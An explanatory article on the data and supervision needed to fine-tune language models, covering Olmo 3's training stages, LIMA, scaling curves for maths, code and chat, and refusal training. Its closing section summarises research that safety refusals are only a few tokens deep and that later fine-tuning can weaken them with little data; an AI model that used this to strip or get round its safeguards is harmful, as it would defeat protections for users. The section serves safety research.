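# Data and supervision needed to fine-tune behaviour and to improve capabilities in language models

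## Fine-tuning, and how its data and supervision are counted

Fine-tuning is further training of a machine-learning model, on a smaller and more selective body of data, after a long first round of training. In the first round, a large language model learns to predict text. It receives a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. It contains a great deal of information, but it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur on web pages. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a base model into an assistant.

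A few hundred examples can make a model decline harmful requests or keep to a set format. To improve its mathematics or programming, developers usually need far more worked examples, automatic marking of a very large number of attempts, or feedback on individual steps. The main proposed explanation is that training on so few examples selects something the model can already do. Testing this explanation requires care about what is being counted in "a few hundred examples".

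### From base model to assistant

Few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for each stage of training a model with 32 billion parameters.

| Stage | Material | Amount | What the training signal compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.5 trillion tokens | Each predicted token with the real one |
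| Mid-training | Selected mathematics, code, questions and answers, instructions | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, then merged | The same |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with a response to imitate | 2.25 million demonstrations | Each predicted token with the demonstrated one |
| Training on preferences | Prompts with a better and a worse response | 200,000 pairs | The two responses with each other |
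| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a checker or a grader | About 105,000 prompts | The model's own attempts, by their scores |

Mid-training is the newest of these names, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. The paper's working definition is any phase between pretraining and the later stages that is longer than fine-tuning, shorter than pretraining, and mixes specialised text into general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics and coding, without losing the general ones. In Olmo 3, mid-training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average on a set of mathematics benchmarks from 48.4 to 69.7, although a further stage on long documents lowered it to 61.4. The mid-training mix also included instructions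 and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for the later stages. The "base" model had therefore already been trained on text that looked like an assistant's work, and the fine-tuning count includes none of it.

In SFT the model learns to reproduce given responses. Each prompt with its response is a demonstration. The quantity that training makes small, the loss, has the form that Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, set out. For one demonstration it is

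$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The $t$-th token of the response is $y_t$, and the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. The symbol $\theta$ represents all the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the prompt and the response so far. The sum runs over the response, and training averages it over all the demonstrations. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the tokens the model did not expect have most of the influence on training.

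Pretraining uses the same formula over whole documents. In SFT, the loss usually excludes the prompt. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeated these stages on a small model from the same institute, computed the SFT loss only on the assistant's tokens. The plain formula weights tokens equally, whether they belong to a greeting or to the decisive line of a proof, and much of the work that Yu and colleagues survey consists of attempts to weight them more sensibly.

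Training on preferences requires two responses to a prompt and a judgement that one is better. The usual method in open models is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. For Olmo 3, the better response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse from one with 0.6 billion. Ettinger and colleagues compared DPO with further SFT on a smaller development model. SFT on the better responses alone lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses paired with the worse ones raised it to 72.9.

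In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from example answers. It writes several complete attempts at each prompt, called rollouts, and training makes the attempts that score above their group's average more probable and the others less so. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained to predict people's judgements. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the second model with an automatic check of correctness. A program compares a mathematical result with the known answer, or runs the code against tests. Olmo 3's mix is not purely of this kind, because another language model grades the general chat. If a prompt is so hard that every attempt fails, no attempt beats the average,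 so the group uses computing time but the model learns nothing from it.

### Behaviour, capability and two awkward cases

Behaviour here means what a model tends to do with its abilities, such as refusing, following a format or adopting a tone. Capability means what it can get right, measured by success on tasks with checkable answers. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds a similar distinction into a statistical model of test scores. In that model, more of a capability never lowers the expected score, but a propensity, such as readiness to take risks, has a suitable range that a model can fall below or exceed.

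The distinction between behaviour and capability is useful but not always clear. Format is the standard example of a behaviour that needs little data or supervision, and that is true of "answer in bullet points". But a prompt may ask for exactly four paragraphs, no commas and a given word in the second sentence, all together. Following these instructions is a capability by the definition above, because a short program can check the response, and it needs data and supervision on the scale of one. Olmo 3's SFT data held about 356,000 demonstrations of precise instruction-following. On IFBench, which tests kinds of constraint that were not in training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.0 after SFT and 34.4 after training on preferences. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 47.6, and three more weeks of it raised the score to 68.1.

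Refusal involves both a tendency to decline and a judgement about when to decline. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 demonstrations, 13 of which showed how to turn down an objectionable request in whole or in part. The model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to go wrong when the intent was implicit. Ten prompts is a small test, but the pattern makes sense. The model picked up the tendency to decline from 13 examples, but to decline only truly harmful requests, it must also work out what a request is for. It must also avoid false refusal, which is declining a harmless request (such as how to kill a frozen computer process) because it resembles a harmful one. A stronger tendency to refuse does not make the model better at distinguishing harmful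 requests from harmless ones.

### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation is training that brings out an ability the model already has, while teaching is training that gives it an ability it lacked. The two are hard to distinguish by a model's scores. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that both can start from the same score, because a model that doesn't display an ability may either have it hidden or lack it, and that the score can rise with more examples in both cases. They add that the distinction matters in practice because a hidden ability may take very little data and computing to bring out, so people with few resources could do it.

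A common way to test whether a model already has a capability is to let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. If a model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts, it looks incapable at pass@1, yet it has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. If training then raises the success rate to 80%, pass@1 rises sharply, but the solution was already within reach. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses this idea to define elicitation as making more probable what the model could already produce within a practical budget of sampling and search, and creation (called teaching here) as extending what the model can reach. The boundary therefore depends on the budget, since a million samples will show more to be already within reach than ten will.

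Li and Liu also argue against treating SFT as mere imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. SFT on solutions from a stronger model, or from a long search, can teach the student things it would never have produced itself, while reinforcement learning that stays close to its starting model may only make rare successes frequent. Neither the choice of method nor a better score is enough to tell whether training added a capability or elicited one the model already had. The boldest claim for elicitation is the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and fine-tuning mostly selects style and format.

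Feedback varies in how much of a response it covers. Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result only. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, an attempt averages more than 10,000 tokens but gets a single score, so a sound argument with a mistake in the last line scores zero, the same as a nonsensical one. Process supervision is feedback on the individual steps of a solution. It can locate the mistake and reward progress on a problem the model never finishes, but a person or a program has to judge every step. A demonstration provides a target for each token, which is more detailed still, but someone or something has to be able to write the solution.

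### How much data is that?

*LIMA*'s 1,000 demonstrations contain about 750,000 tokens. The researchers trained on them repeatedly and kept a version from between the fifth and tenth passes. They took 750 of the examples from web forums and how-to sites and wrote the answers to 200 more by hand, so the dataset took a lot of work despite its small size. Olmo 3's largest block of SFT data has about 753,000 mathematical demonstrations but covers only roughly 47,000 distinct problems, because each appears 16 times with different solutions. The 200,000 preference pairs required no human comparisons, because the developers assumed that the larger model's response was the better one.

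A training stage that uses fewer examples can take more computing time. One SFT run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo took 36 hours on 256 graphics processors, or 384 processor-days, for two passes over 2.25 million demonstrations. The three-week extension of its reinforcement learning used 224 processors, or about 4,700 processor-days. It took about twelve times as much computing as the SFT run, with fewer than a twentieth as many prompts as there were demonstrations. Most of the computing in such a run goes into generating the model's attempts at the prompts. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation took about five times as much computing as the training updates for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about fourteen times as much for a 7-billion-parameter model.

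Two other units describe the change in the model. The first is the number of trained parameters, which varies because a developer can leave the original weights fixed and train only a small added set, called an adapter (LoRA is the most common kind). The second is the number of bits of usable information the model takes from its data, which Donoway and colleagues estimate from the loss.

These counts can differ widely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-Math, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a single algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. This was the smallest possible training set counted by prompts or human labels, but each training step used 128 copies of the problem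 with eight attempts at each copy. That makes 1,024 rollouts per step, or about two million over the planned 2,000 steps. The researchers had also chosen the problem by first training on a set of 1,209 problems for 500 steps, although many others worked nearly as well. They say the method saves no computing and may need more.

Before any training, the model could already complete every step of the problem except the final cube root with high probability. In 128 samples, it gave the recorded answer, 12.8, about 6% of the time, and 12.7, which is more accurate, 58% of the time. Some of the gain from training also came from better answer formatting rather than better mathematics. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any final answer that the checker could read, right or wrong, training on the same single problem raised the model's score to 65.4%, which was four-fifths of the whole gain. The remaining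 seven points depended on rewarding the right answer, and Wang and colleagues take them as a sign of something beyond format.

The amount of supervision used with the sail problem is small or large depending on the unit, and even in one unit it has several possible explanations. It might depend on the kind of target, with tone and format inherently needing less than reasoning. It might depend on what the model has already learned, in which case one problem was enough because the model could nearly solve it. Or it might depend on the kind of feedback, since a bare verdict on a long attempt provides little information and the procedure has to collect many of them. These explanations are hard to separate because the three factors vary together in practice. Developers mostly use demonstrations to set the tone of models already trained on a lot of polite prose, and scored attempts for problems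 that the models often fail.

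## How behaviour and capability improve as examples are added

The kind of feedback is the easiest of these three factors to hold fixed. Researchers can fine-tune copies of one base model on increasingly large sets of demonstrations, with no other training, and compare how scores for chat, mathematics, code and following precise instructions change. Several groups have done this since 2023. Chat quality usually levels off first, but the contrast with mathematics and code is less clear than usually described, and some of it comes from how each group measured success.

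### A thousand demonstrations

For *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues wanted the prompts to be as varied as possible and the answers to sound alike. They took 400 highly rated questions across many subjects, each with its top answer, from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They filtered out answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They added 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and picked 150 stories and poems by hand from a writing forum on Reddit. The 200 hand-written answers had a uniform, helpful tone, and the researchers edited 50 examples from an older collection of language tasks to match.

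They then gathered answers to 300 new prompts from LIMA and five other systems, and asked crowd workers which of two answers they preferred, if either. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Google Bard's in 58%, using the April 2023 versions of those systems. The most relevant comparison for data quantity was with Alpaca 65B, which the researchers had fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples. The workers tended to prefer LIMA, which was fine-tuned on 1,000.

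A separate experiment varied only the number of training examples, using a 7-billion-parameter model and data from Stack Exchange alone. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the grades stayed flat as the training set grew up to sixteenfold. Filtering poor answers out of the training data raised the grade by half a point when the set was held at 2,000 examples.

Adding a few examples helped when they showed the model something it had not yet seen. The 1,000 demonstrations included no multi-turn conversations, and LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns in such conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and fine-tuned again from the base model, it failed in 1 of 46 turns. Six examples of structured documents also seemed enough for the model to write a marketing plan under requested headings, although the researchers tried only a few such prompts.

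Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. As originally worded, the hypothesis is that alignment (fine-tuning into an assistant) teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text in the style of a textbook, a forum joker or a patient expert, and on this view fine-tuning makes one of those styles the default. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough. The original wording doesn't specify what evidence would count against the hypothesis, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates it in terms of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

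The experiments support the claim about manner much better than the claim about capabilities. The crowd workers and ChatGPT judged open-ended answers, so their judgements could not show whether 1,000 demonstrations had brought the model to its limit in mathematics or programming. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the extra examples added more prompts but not more kinds of prompt, which limits what can be concluded from the flat grades.

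### Chat, mathematics and code compared

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, compared the three kinds of target by fine-tuning LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on fractions of three datasets, one dataset at a time. The mathematics set contains worked solutions to GSM8K's grade-school word problems, the code set is Code Alpaca, and the chat set consists of users' conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. They tested the models on GSM8K problems not used in training, the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, and MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10.

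| Share of each dataset | Mathematics examples | 7B | 33B | Code examples | 7B | 33B | Chat examples | 7B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 430 | 12.7% | 29.2% | 78 | 5.5% | 14.0% | 336 | 4.00 | 2.30 |
| 1/64 | 1,720 | 22.7% | 44.6% | 312 | 9.1% | 18.6% | 1,344 | 5.11 | 5.99 |
| 1/16 | 6,883 | 35.9% | 54.6% | 1,251 | 12.2% | 22.0% | 5,378 | 5.61 | 6.17 |
| 1/4 | 27,535 | 43.4% | 56.1% | 5,005 | 11.6% | 25.6% | 21,515 | 5.85 | 6.66 |
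| All | 110,142 | 49.1% | 57.9% | 20,022 | 18.4% | 26.8% | 86,060 | 5.88 | 6.63 |

The 33-billion-parameter model's chat score rises from 2.30 to 5.99 between 336 and 1,344 examples, but the next 64-fold increase in data adds only 0.64. Mathematics scores rise with every increase in data at every model size. Code scores rise steadily at 33 billion parameters but not in the smaller models. Dong and colleagues suggest this may be because Code Alpaca's exercises differ from HumanEval's. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so some of the unevenness is also noise. The 7-billion-parameter model's dip between 1,251 and 5,005 examples is a difference of one problem.

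However, mathematics also levels off in the larger model, which makes 88% of its total gain by 6,883 examples and gains 3.3 percentage points from the remaining sixteen-fold increase. Many of the later examples also repeat earlier problems, since the 110,142 solutions cover only about 7,500 problems. If the solutions were spread evenly over the problems, a random quarter of them would include nearly every problem, and the last step in the table would add almost nothing but alternative solutions to those problems.

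The clearest result is that 430 mathematics demonstrations gave a better mathematics score than all 86,060 chat examples at all three model sizes (29.2% against 26.1% at 33 billion parameters). The amount of chat data made little difference to the mathematics score when Dong and colleagues mixed the datasets. As they increased the mathematics and code data, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 18% to 48% with 1,344 chat examples and from 17% to 48% with all 86,060.

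The separation also holds in the other direction. The 33-billion-parameter model with only mathematics training scored 3.18 for chat. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) similarly reports that training the later Qwen2.5 models on about 18,000 mathematics problems improved their reasoning but not their ability to follow instructions.

### What a doubling of the data does

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of supervised data without repeated problems by fine-tuning LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models on the 7,473 original GSM8K problems and on fractions of that set down to 1/32. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points, but this log-linear pattern was stable only with at least an eighth of the data. Better base models gained less from each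 doubling.

After training on the full set, the 7-, 13- and 33-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA reach accuracies of 35.9%, 43.0% and 54.6%. Dong and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, report the same figures for a sixteenth of their larger set, so both papers may describe the same runs. If so, all the accuracy Dong and colleagues gained from using more of their data came from extra solutions to problems already in the smaller set.

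Yuan and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with putting eight worked examples in the base model's prompt, which requires no training. The smallest LLaMA solved 11.0% of the test problems with the prompt and 35.9% after fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 went from 56.8% to 63.2%. They attribute the smaller gain to better models having already learned more of the reasoning in pretraining, which left less for fine-tuning to add.

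With eight examples in its prompt, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA solved 35.6% of the mathematics problems. The copy that Dong and colleagues fine-tuned on 430 demonstrations, at the lower end of the curve, solved 29.2%, so fine-tuning had not yet brought out everything the base model could already do. A curve can therefore rise over much of its length because fine-tuning is eliciting abilities the base model already had.

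Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to more tasks and to newer models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned each base model on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, as far as each dataset lasted, and fitted the accuracies with a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

$P$ is the accuracy in per cent and $D$ is the number of demonstrations. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ by model and task, and a larger $b$ means a flatter curve. For mathematics with Llama-3-8B, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, so 1,000 demonstrations should give an accuracy of $19.47 \times 1000^{1/7.66}$, or about 48%. Doubling $D$ multiplies the accuracy by $2^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.095, from any starting point, so 2,000 demonstrations should give about 52.5%. Doubling the accuracy would take about 200 times as many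 demonstrations ($2^{7.66}$).

The same calculation for the other fitted curves gives the relative gain in accuracy from each doubling.

| Task and training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.5% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| Questions that need several facts (SubQA) | 9.3% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Coding (StarCoder Self-Align) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 10.2% |
| Precise instructions (Conifer) | 6.0% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
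| Precise instructions (Dolly) | 3.3% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

In two of the three models, doubling the data improves coding less than doubling the Conifer data improves precise instruction-following, so these figures don't divide neatly into behaviours that level off and capabilities that keep improving. IFEval, the instruction-following test used here, checks explicit constraints as IFBench does, so continued improvement with more data is unsurprising. The size of the gain also depends on which data is used. Doubling Conifer, whose prompts are full of constraints, improves Llama-3-8B's score nearly twice as much as doubling Dolly, whose prompts are ordinary requests.

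The power law is a fair summary of the range that Raghavendra and colleagues tested, but that range is narrow. The mathematics curve runs from 100 to 7,500 demonstrations, and the SubQA curve stops at 2,700. Over so narrow a range, a power law and a log-linear relation look much alike, but they predict different gains from larger datasets. The power law implies that each doubling adds more percentage points than the one before (3.4 points from 100 to 200 demonstrations, 5.4 from 3,750 to 7,500). Yuan and colleagues instead found a constant gain per doubling, and the gain shrinks for the larger model in the table from Dong and colleagues. The fitted curve would pass 100% accuracy at roughly 280,000 demonstrations, so the power law must stop holding before then. It also gives an accuracy of zero with no demonstrations, regardless of what the base model can do, so it is a poor way to estimate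 how much of the score came from fine-tuning.

Studies also appear to conflict over model size. Raghavendra and colleagues report that larger models improve faster with more data, while Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. Part of the disagreement comes from whether improvement is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. In the mathematics fits for Llama 3, doubling the number of demonstrations multiplies the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model by 1.10 and that of the 70-billion-parameter model by 1.08. But the larger model starts higher, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 demonstrations raises its accuracy by about 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the smaller model. The researchers also made fewer training runs at 70 billion parameters because of the cost, and a difference of less than a point is weak evidence for a general rule.

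### Format errors and reasoning errors

A rising score doesn't show what the model is getting better at, so Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, each in its base version and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. The fine-tuning examples all had the same form, a chain of smaller questions with their answers, followed by the final result. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked each wrong answer separately for departures from this form and for faulty reasoning, and in mathematics also for arithmetic errors.

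Format errors levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall up to the full set. This evidence supports the hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues as it applies to form, but suggests that fine-tuning changes more than form.

Raghavendra and colleagues support this with correlations, which are weaker evidence than the counts. In mathematics, the number of reasoning errors closely tracks the total number of wrong answers, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect straight line). But the number of format errors tracks it almost as closely, at 0.93. The gap is wider for questions that need several facts, with 0.99 for reasoning errors and 0.83 for format errors, although that test has only 100 questions. Each figure comes from four versions of one model. They also used GPT-4o to check only the wrong answers for reasoning errors, so if most wrong answers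 contain one, the two counts must rise and fall together.

The drop in reasoning errors also does not show whether the model learned to reason better or learned to use reasoning it already had, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. A separate experiment, using news from after the model's pretraining, tests more directly whether fine-tuning can add knowledge.

*An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) gives a more recent example of the same split. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out which functions in a program call which others. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. After fine-tuning on 8,454 programs, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 65.1, ahead of GPT-5.4 without any fine-tuning, at 60.0. An audit of the failures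 found that the training data mostly fixed bookkeeping mismatches, which made up most of the small models' remaining errors. This many programs were not enough to fix mistakes about what the code does, which dominated in the larger models. The small model probably scored higher because it was trained on thousands of examples of what the benchmark counts as a correct answer, not because it understands programs better than GPT-5.4, which had no such examples.

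### Correct answers and preferred answers

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested how *LIMA* had measured success. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 demonstrations from GSM8K, then gave both the same mathematics test. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the problems and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. They then asked GPT-4o to choose the better answer in each pair, using the instructions given to LIMA's judges. GPT-4o chose the LIMA-trained model's answer in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K-trained model's in 0.24%.

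The judge had no answer key, and Raghavendra and colleagues attribute its choices to style. The LIMA-trained model gave chatbot-style explanations, while the other produced terse chains of questions and answers like those in its training data. Because the judge was a model, the test doesn't show that people would have chosen as badly. Preference did match accuracy on questions that need several facts, where the model trained for the task was right more often (36% against 21%) and GPT-4o preferred it by 57% to 20%.

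Still, if a judge can prefer the less accurate model by such a margin, its grades can't show that more data wouldn't improve accuracy further. This weakens the flat grades in *LIMA* as evidence about capabilities, and it also affects the chat column in the experiment by Dong and colleagues, which GPT-4 graded. An early plateau may mean that the model has little left to learn, or that its answers already have everything the judge rewards. Either explanation could apply to *SFT-TA* (2025), which fine-tuned models to find themes in texts and where the win rate rose most between 100 and 300 examples and little from there to 900.

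Both training sets in this comparison had 1,000 demonstrations, but one gave three times the mathematics accuracy of the other. According to the fitted curve, training on all 7,500 GSM8K demonstrations would give about 62% accuracy, so the first 1,000 had already taken the model three-quarters of the way there. For this model and test, the choice of examples affected accuracy more than a sevenfold increase in their number.

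### Newer models and larger datasets

Most of these curves come from models of 2023 and 2024 and from school-level problems. In the closest large replication, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned more than 1,000 models from twelve base models with roughly 7 billion parameters each, using ten datasets of chat, code, mathematics and older language tasks. For three of the base models, they compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 and found that the larger sets did not consistently improve accuracy.

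This finding seems to strengthen the *LIMA* result, since the tests included mathematics and code. It is good evidence that adding examples brings no general improvement, but weaker evidence that mathematics stops improving at 1,000 examples. Harada and colleagues trained each model on one kind of data and tested it on everything, and an overall comparison can hide gains on the tests that match the training data. The match mattered in their results at 1,000 examples, where the mathematics datasets raised mathematics scores in particular.

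They also found that the best predictor of improvement was the probability the base model assigned to the training text, ahead of how similar the training data and the test were in subject. This fits the view that fine-tuning works best when it selects something close to what the model would already write.

LIMA's examples did no better in their experiments than equally large random samples from Alpaca and UltraChat, two datasets whose makers put much less work into each example. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) compared LIMA with the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca by training Llama-2-7B on each, and found that which dataset did better depended on the training settings. All such rankings therefore call for caution, because small differences between datasets, and perhaps small bends in a curve, can come from settings that suit one amount of data better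 than another. Raghavendra and colleagues, for instance, changed the number of examples per training step as their datasets grew, because they had found that it had a large effect on small datasets.

In the most recent measurements, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on two tasks from customers of their company, Baseten. Increasing the training data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples reduced the loss on unseen examples by about 20% on one task and 8% on the other. The loss fell by nearly the same proportion for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the value of extra data depended much more on the task than on model size, at least over this range.

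However, a 20% lower loss does not mean that answers are 20% better. When O'Neill and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in their settings, a lower loss usually went with better answers. But when they trained on the same 5,000 examples for more than two passes, the loss rose while the graded quality of the answers held steady or improved. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2023, and chose their version of LIMA by reading its answers rather than by its loss.

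Performance on some tasks with checkable answers also levels off early. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to extract the overlapping, unique and conflicting content of texts. A tenth of the training data produced a large jump in accuracy, and going beyond a quarter added little. Such tasks presumably need few examples when the base model can already do most of what they involve.

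Written-out reasoning on hard problems is at the other extreme. *OpenThoughts* (2025) scaled its demonstrations in mathematics, code and science to 1.2 million and still reported strong gains, though performance dipped and jumped too irregularly for a smooth formula to predict.

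## Teaching refusal with a few hundred examples

Declining plainly harmful requests is one of the behaviours that fine-tuning can teach with the fewest examples. The LIMA model picked up the tendency from 13 demonstrations. But the few hundred examples that make a model refuse harmful requests also make it refuse harmless ones that sound harmful, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help.

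### How few refusals are enough

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) started with 20,000 general demonstrations from the Alpaca dataset and added between 100 and 2,000 safe responses to harmful requests. They took the requests from an existing set of questions meant to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. They used GPT-3.5 to turn each question into an instruction and write a response, usually a refusal, and then reviewed the responses by hand. They then trained adapters for LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and for Falcon 7B, another open model.

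With no safety examples, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked themselves. Adding only 100 safety examples made its responses less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. Bianchi and colleagues put the necessary amount at about 3% of the training data. They measured harmfulness mainly with a separate model that predicts people's ratings of it. This model also rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful, but a version retrained to correct this showed the same trend, as did OpenAI's moderation tool.

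The refusals had almost no effect on the model's other abilities. Even with 2,000 of them, the model correctly answered 77.1% of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ test, compared with 77.2% without any. Its scores on two tests of science and everyday physical knowledge changed by less than half a point.

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) reduced the supervision further by fine-tuning base models on responses alone, without the requests. To 1,000 ordinary responses they added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues, most of which explain why the assistant is declining. They compared these models with others trained on the same responses paired with their requests. The table shows the results for 500 refusals mixed with responses from Alpaca. The figures for harmful requests are averages over four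 test sets.

| Base model | Harmful requests declined: no refusals in training, responses only | 500 refusals, responses only | 500 refusals, with requests | Harmless look-alikes declined: 500 refusals, responses only | 500 refusals, with requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 88% | 92% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 62% | 91% | 24% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 49% | 89% | 12% | 24% |
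| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 45% | 90% | 14% | 34% |

Every model trained on responses alone declined harmful requests much more often than harmless ones, although its fine-tuning data contained no harmful requests. The refusals in that data mention the acts they concern, such as breaking into a house, so the models could learn which topics go with declining. But the data didn't show that requests about those topics should be refused, so the models must have learned that connection in pretraining.

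Of the four models here, only Gemma-2-9B supports An and colleagues' conclusion that models refuse almost as often after training on responses alone as after training on pairs of requests and responses. The other three fall far short, and the results vary with the ordinary responses in the mix. When the ordinary responses came from LIMA, Llama-3.1-8B declined 85% of harmful requests after training on responses alone and 77% after training on pairs, but it also declined 29% of the harmless look-alikes after training on responses alone, compared with 13% after training on pairs. Mistral-7B's refusal rate with the same data fell from 60% to 41% as the number of refusals rose from 100 to 500. The paired requests therefore make the behaviour reliable.

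A prompt can make a base model refuse harmful requests without any fine-tuning. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) gave base models a prompt containing a general instruction to be safe and helpful and five worked examples, three of them refusals. With this prompt, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 4% of the plainly harmful requests in the AdvBench test set.

### One decision in the first few words

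If so little supervision is enough, the model must already have most of what refusing requires. One requirement is recognising harm. Bianchi and colleagues found that the LLaMA model trained without safety examples usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but still wrote in support of the claim when instructed to. It had some grasp of what was wrong with the claim but did not act on it. This model had already learned from Alpaca's general demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model knows. "Base LLMs refuse too", a 2024 study, provides more direct evidence, finding that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests.

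The other requirement is writing the refusal, which a base model can mostly do already once it is given the opening words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two base models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B produced harmful output in 69% of cases and Gemma-7B in 85%. Starting each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rates to 2% and 1%. The models had learned from ordinary writing that text that begins by declining usually goes on declining.

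Safety training seems to make use of this. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96% of its responses to the same instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues also found that the token probabilities of chat models differed from those of their base models far more at the first few tokens of a response than later on. This is probably because low-probability tokens contribute most to the loss. In a refusal, the base model assigns the lowest probability to the opening, and the rest needs little correction. Because the change is concentrated in the first few tokens, later fine-tuning can weaken refusal with little data.

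Supplying an opening by hand doesn't determine when the model should refuse. A base model made to begin with an apology would presumably refuse harmless requests too, such as one for a bread recipe. The only thing left for training to teach is whether to open the response by declining or by helping.

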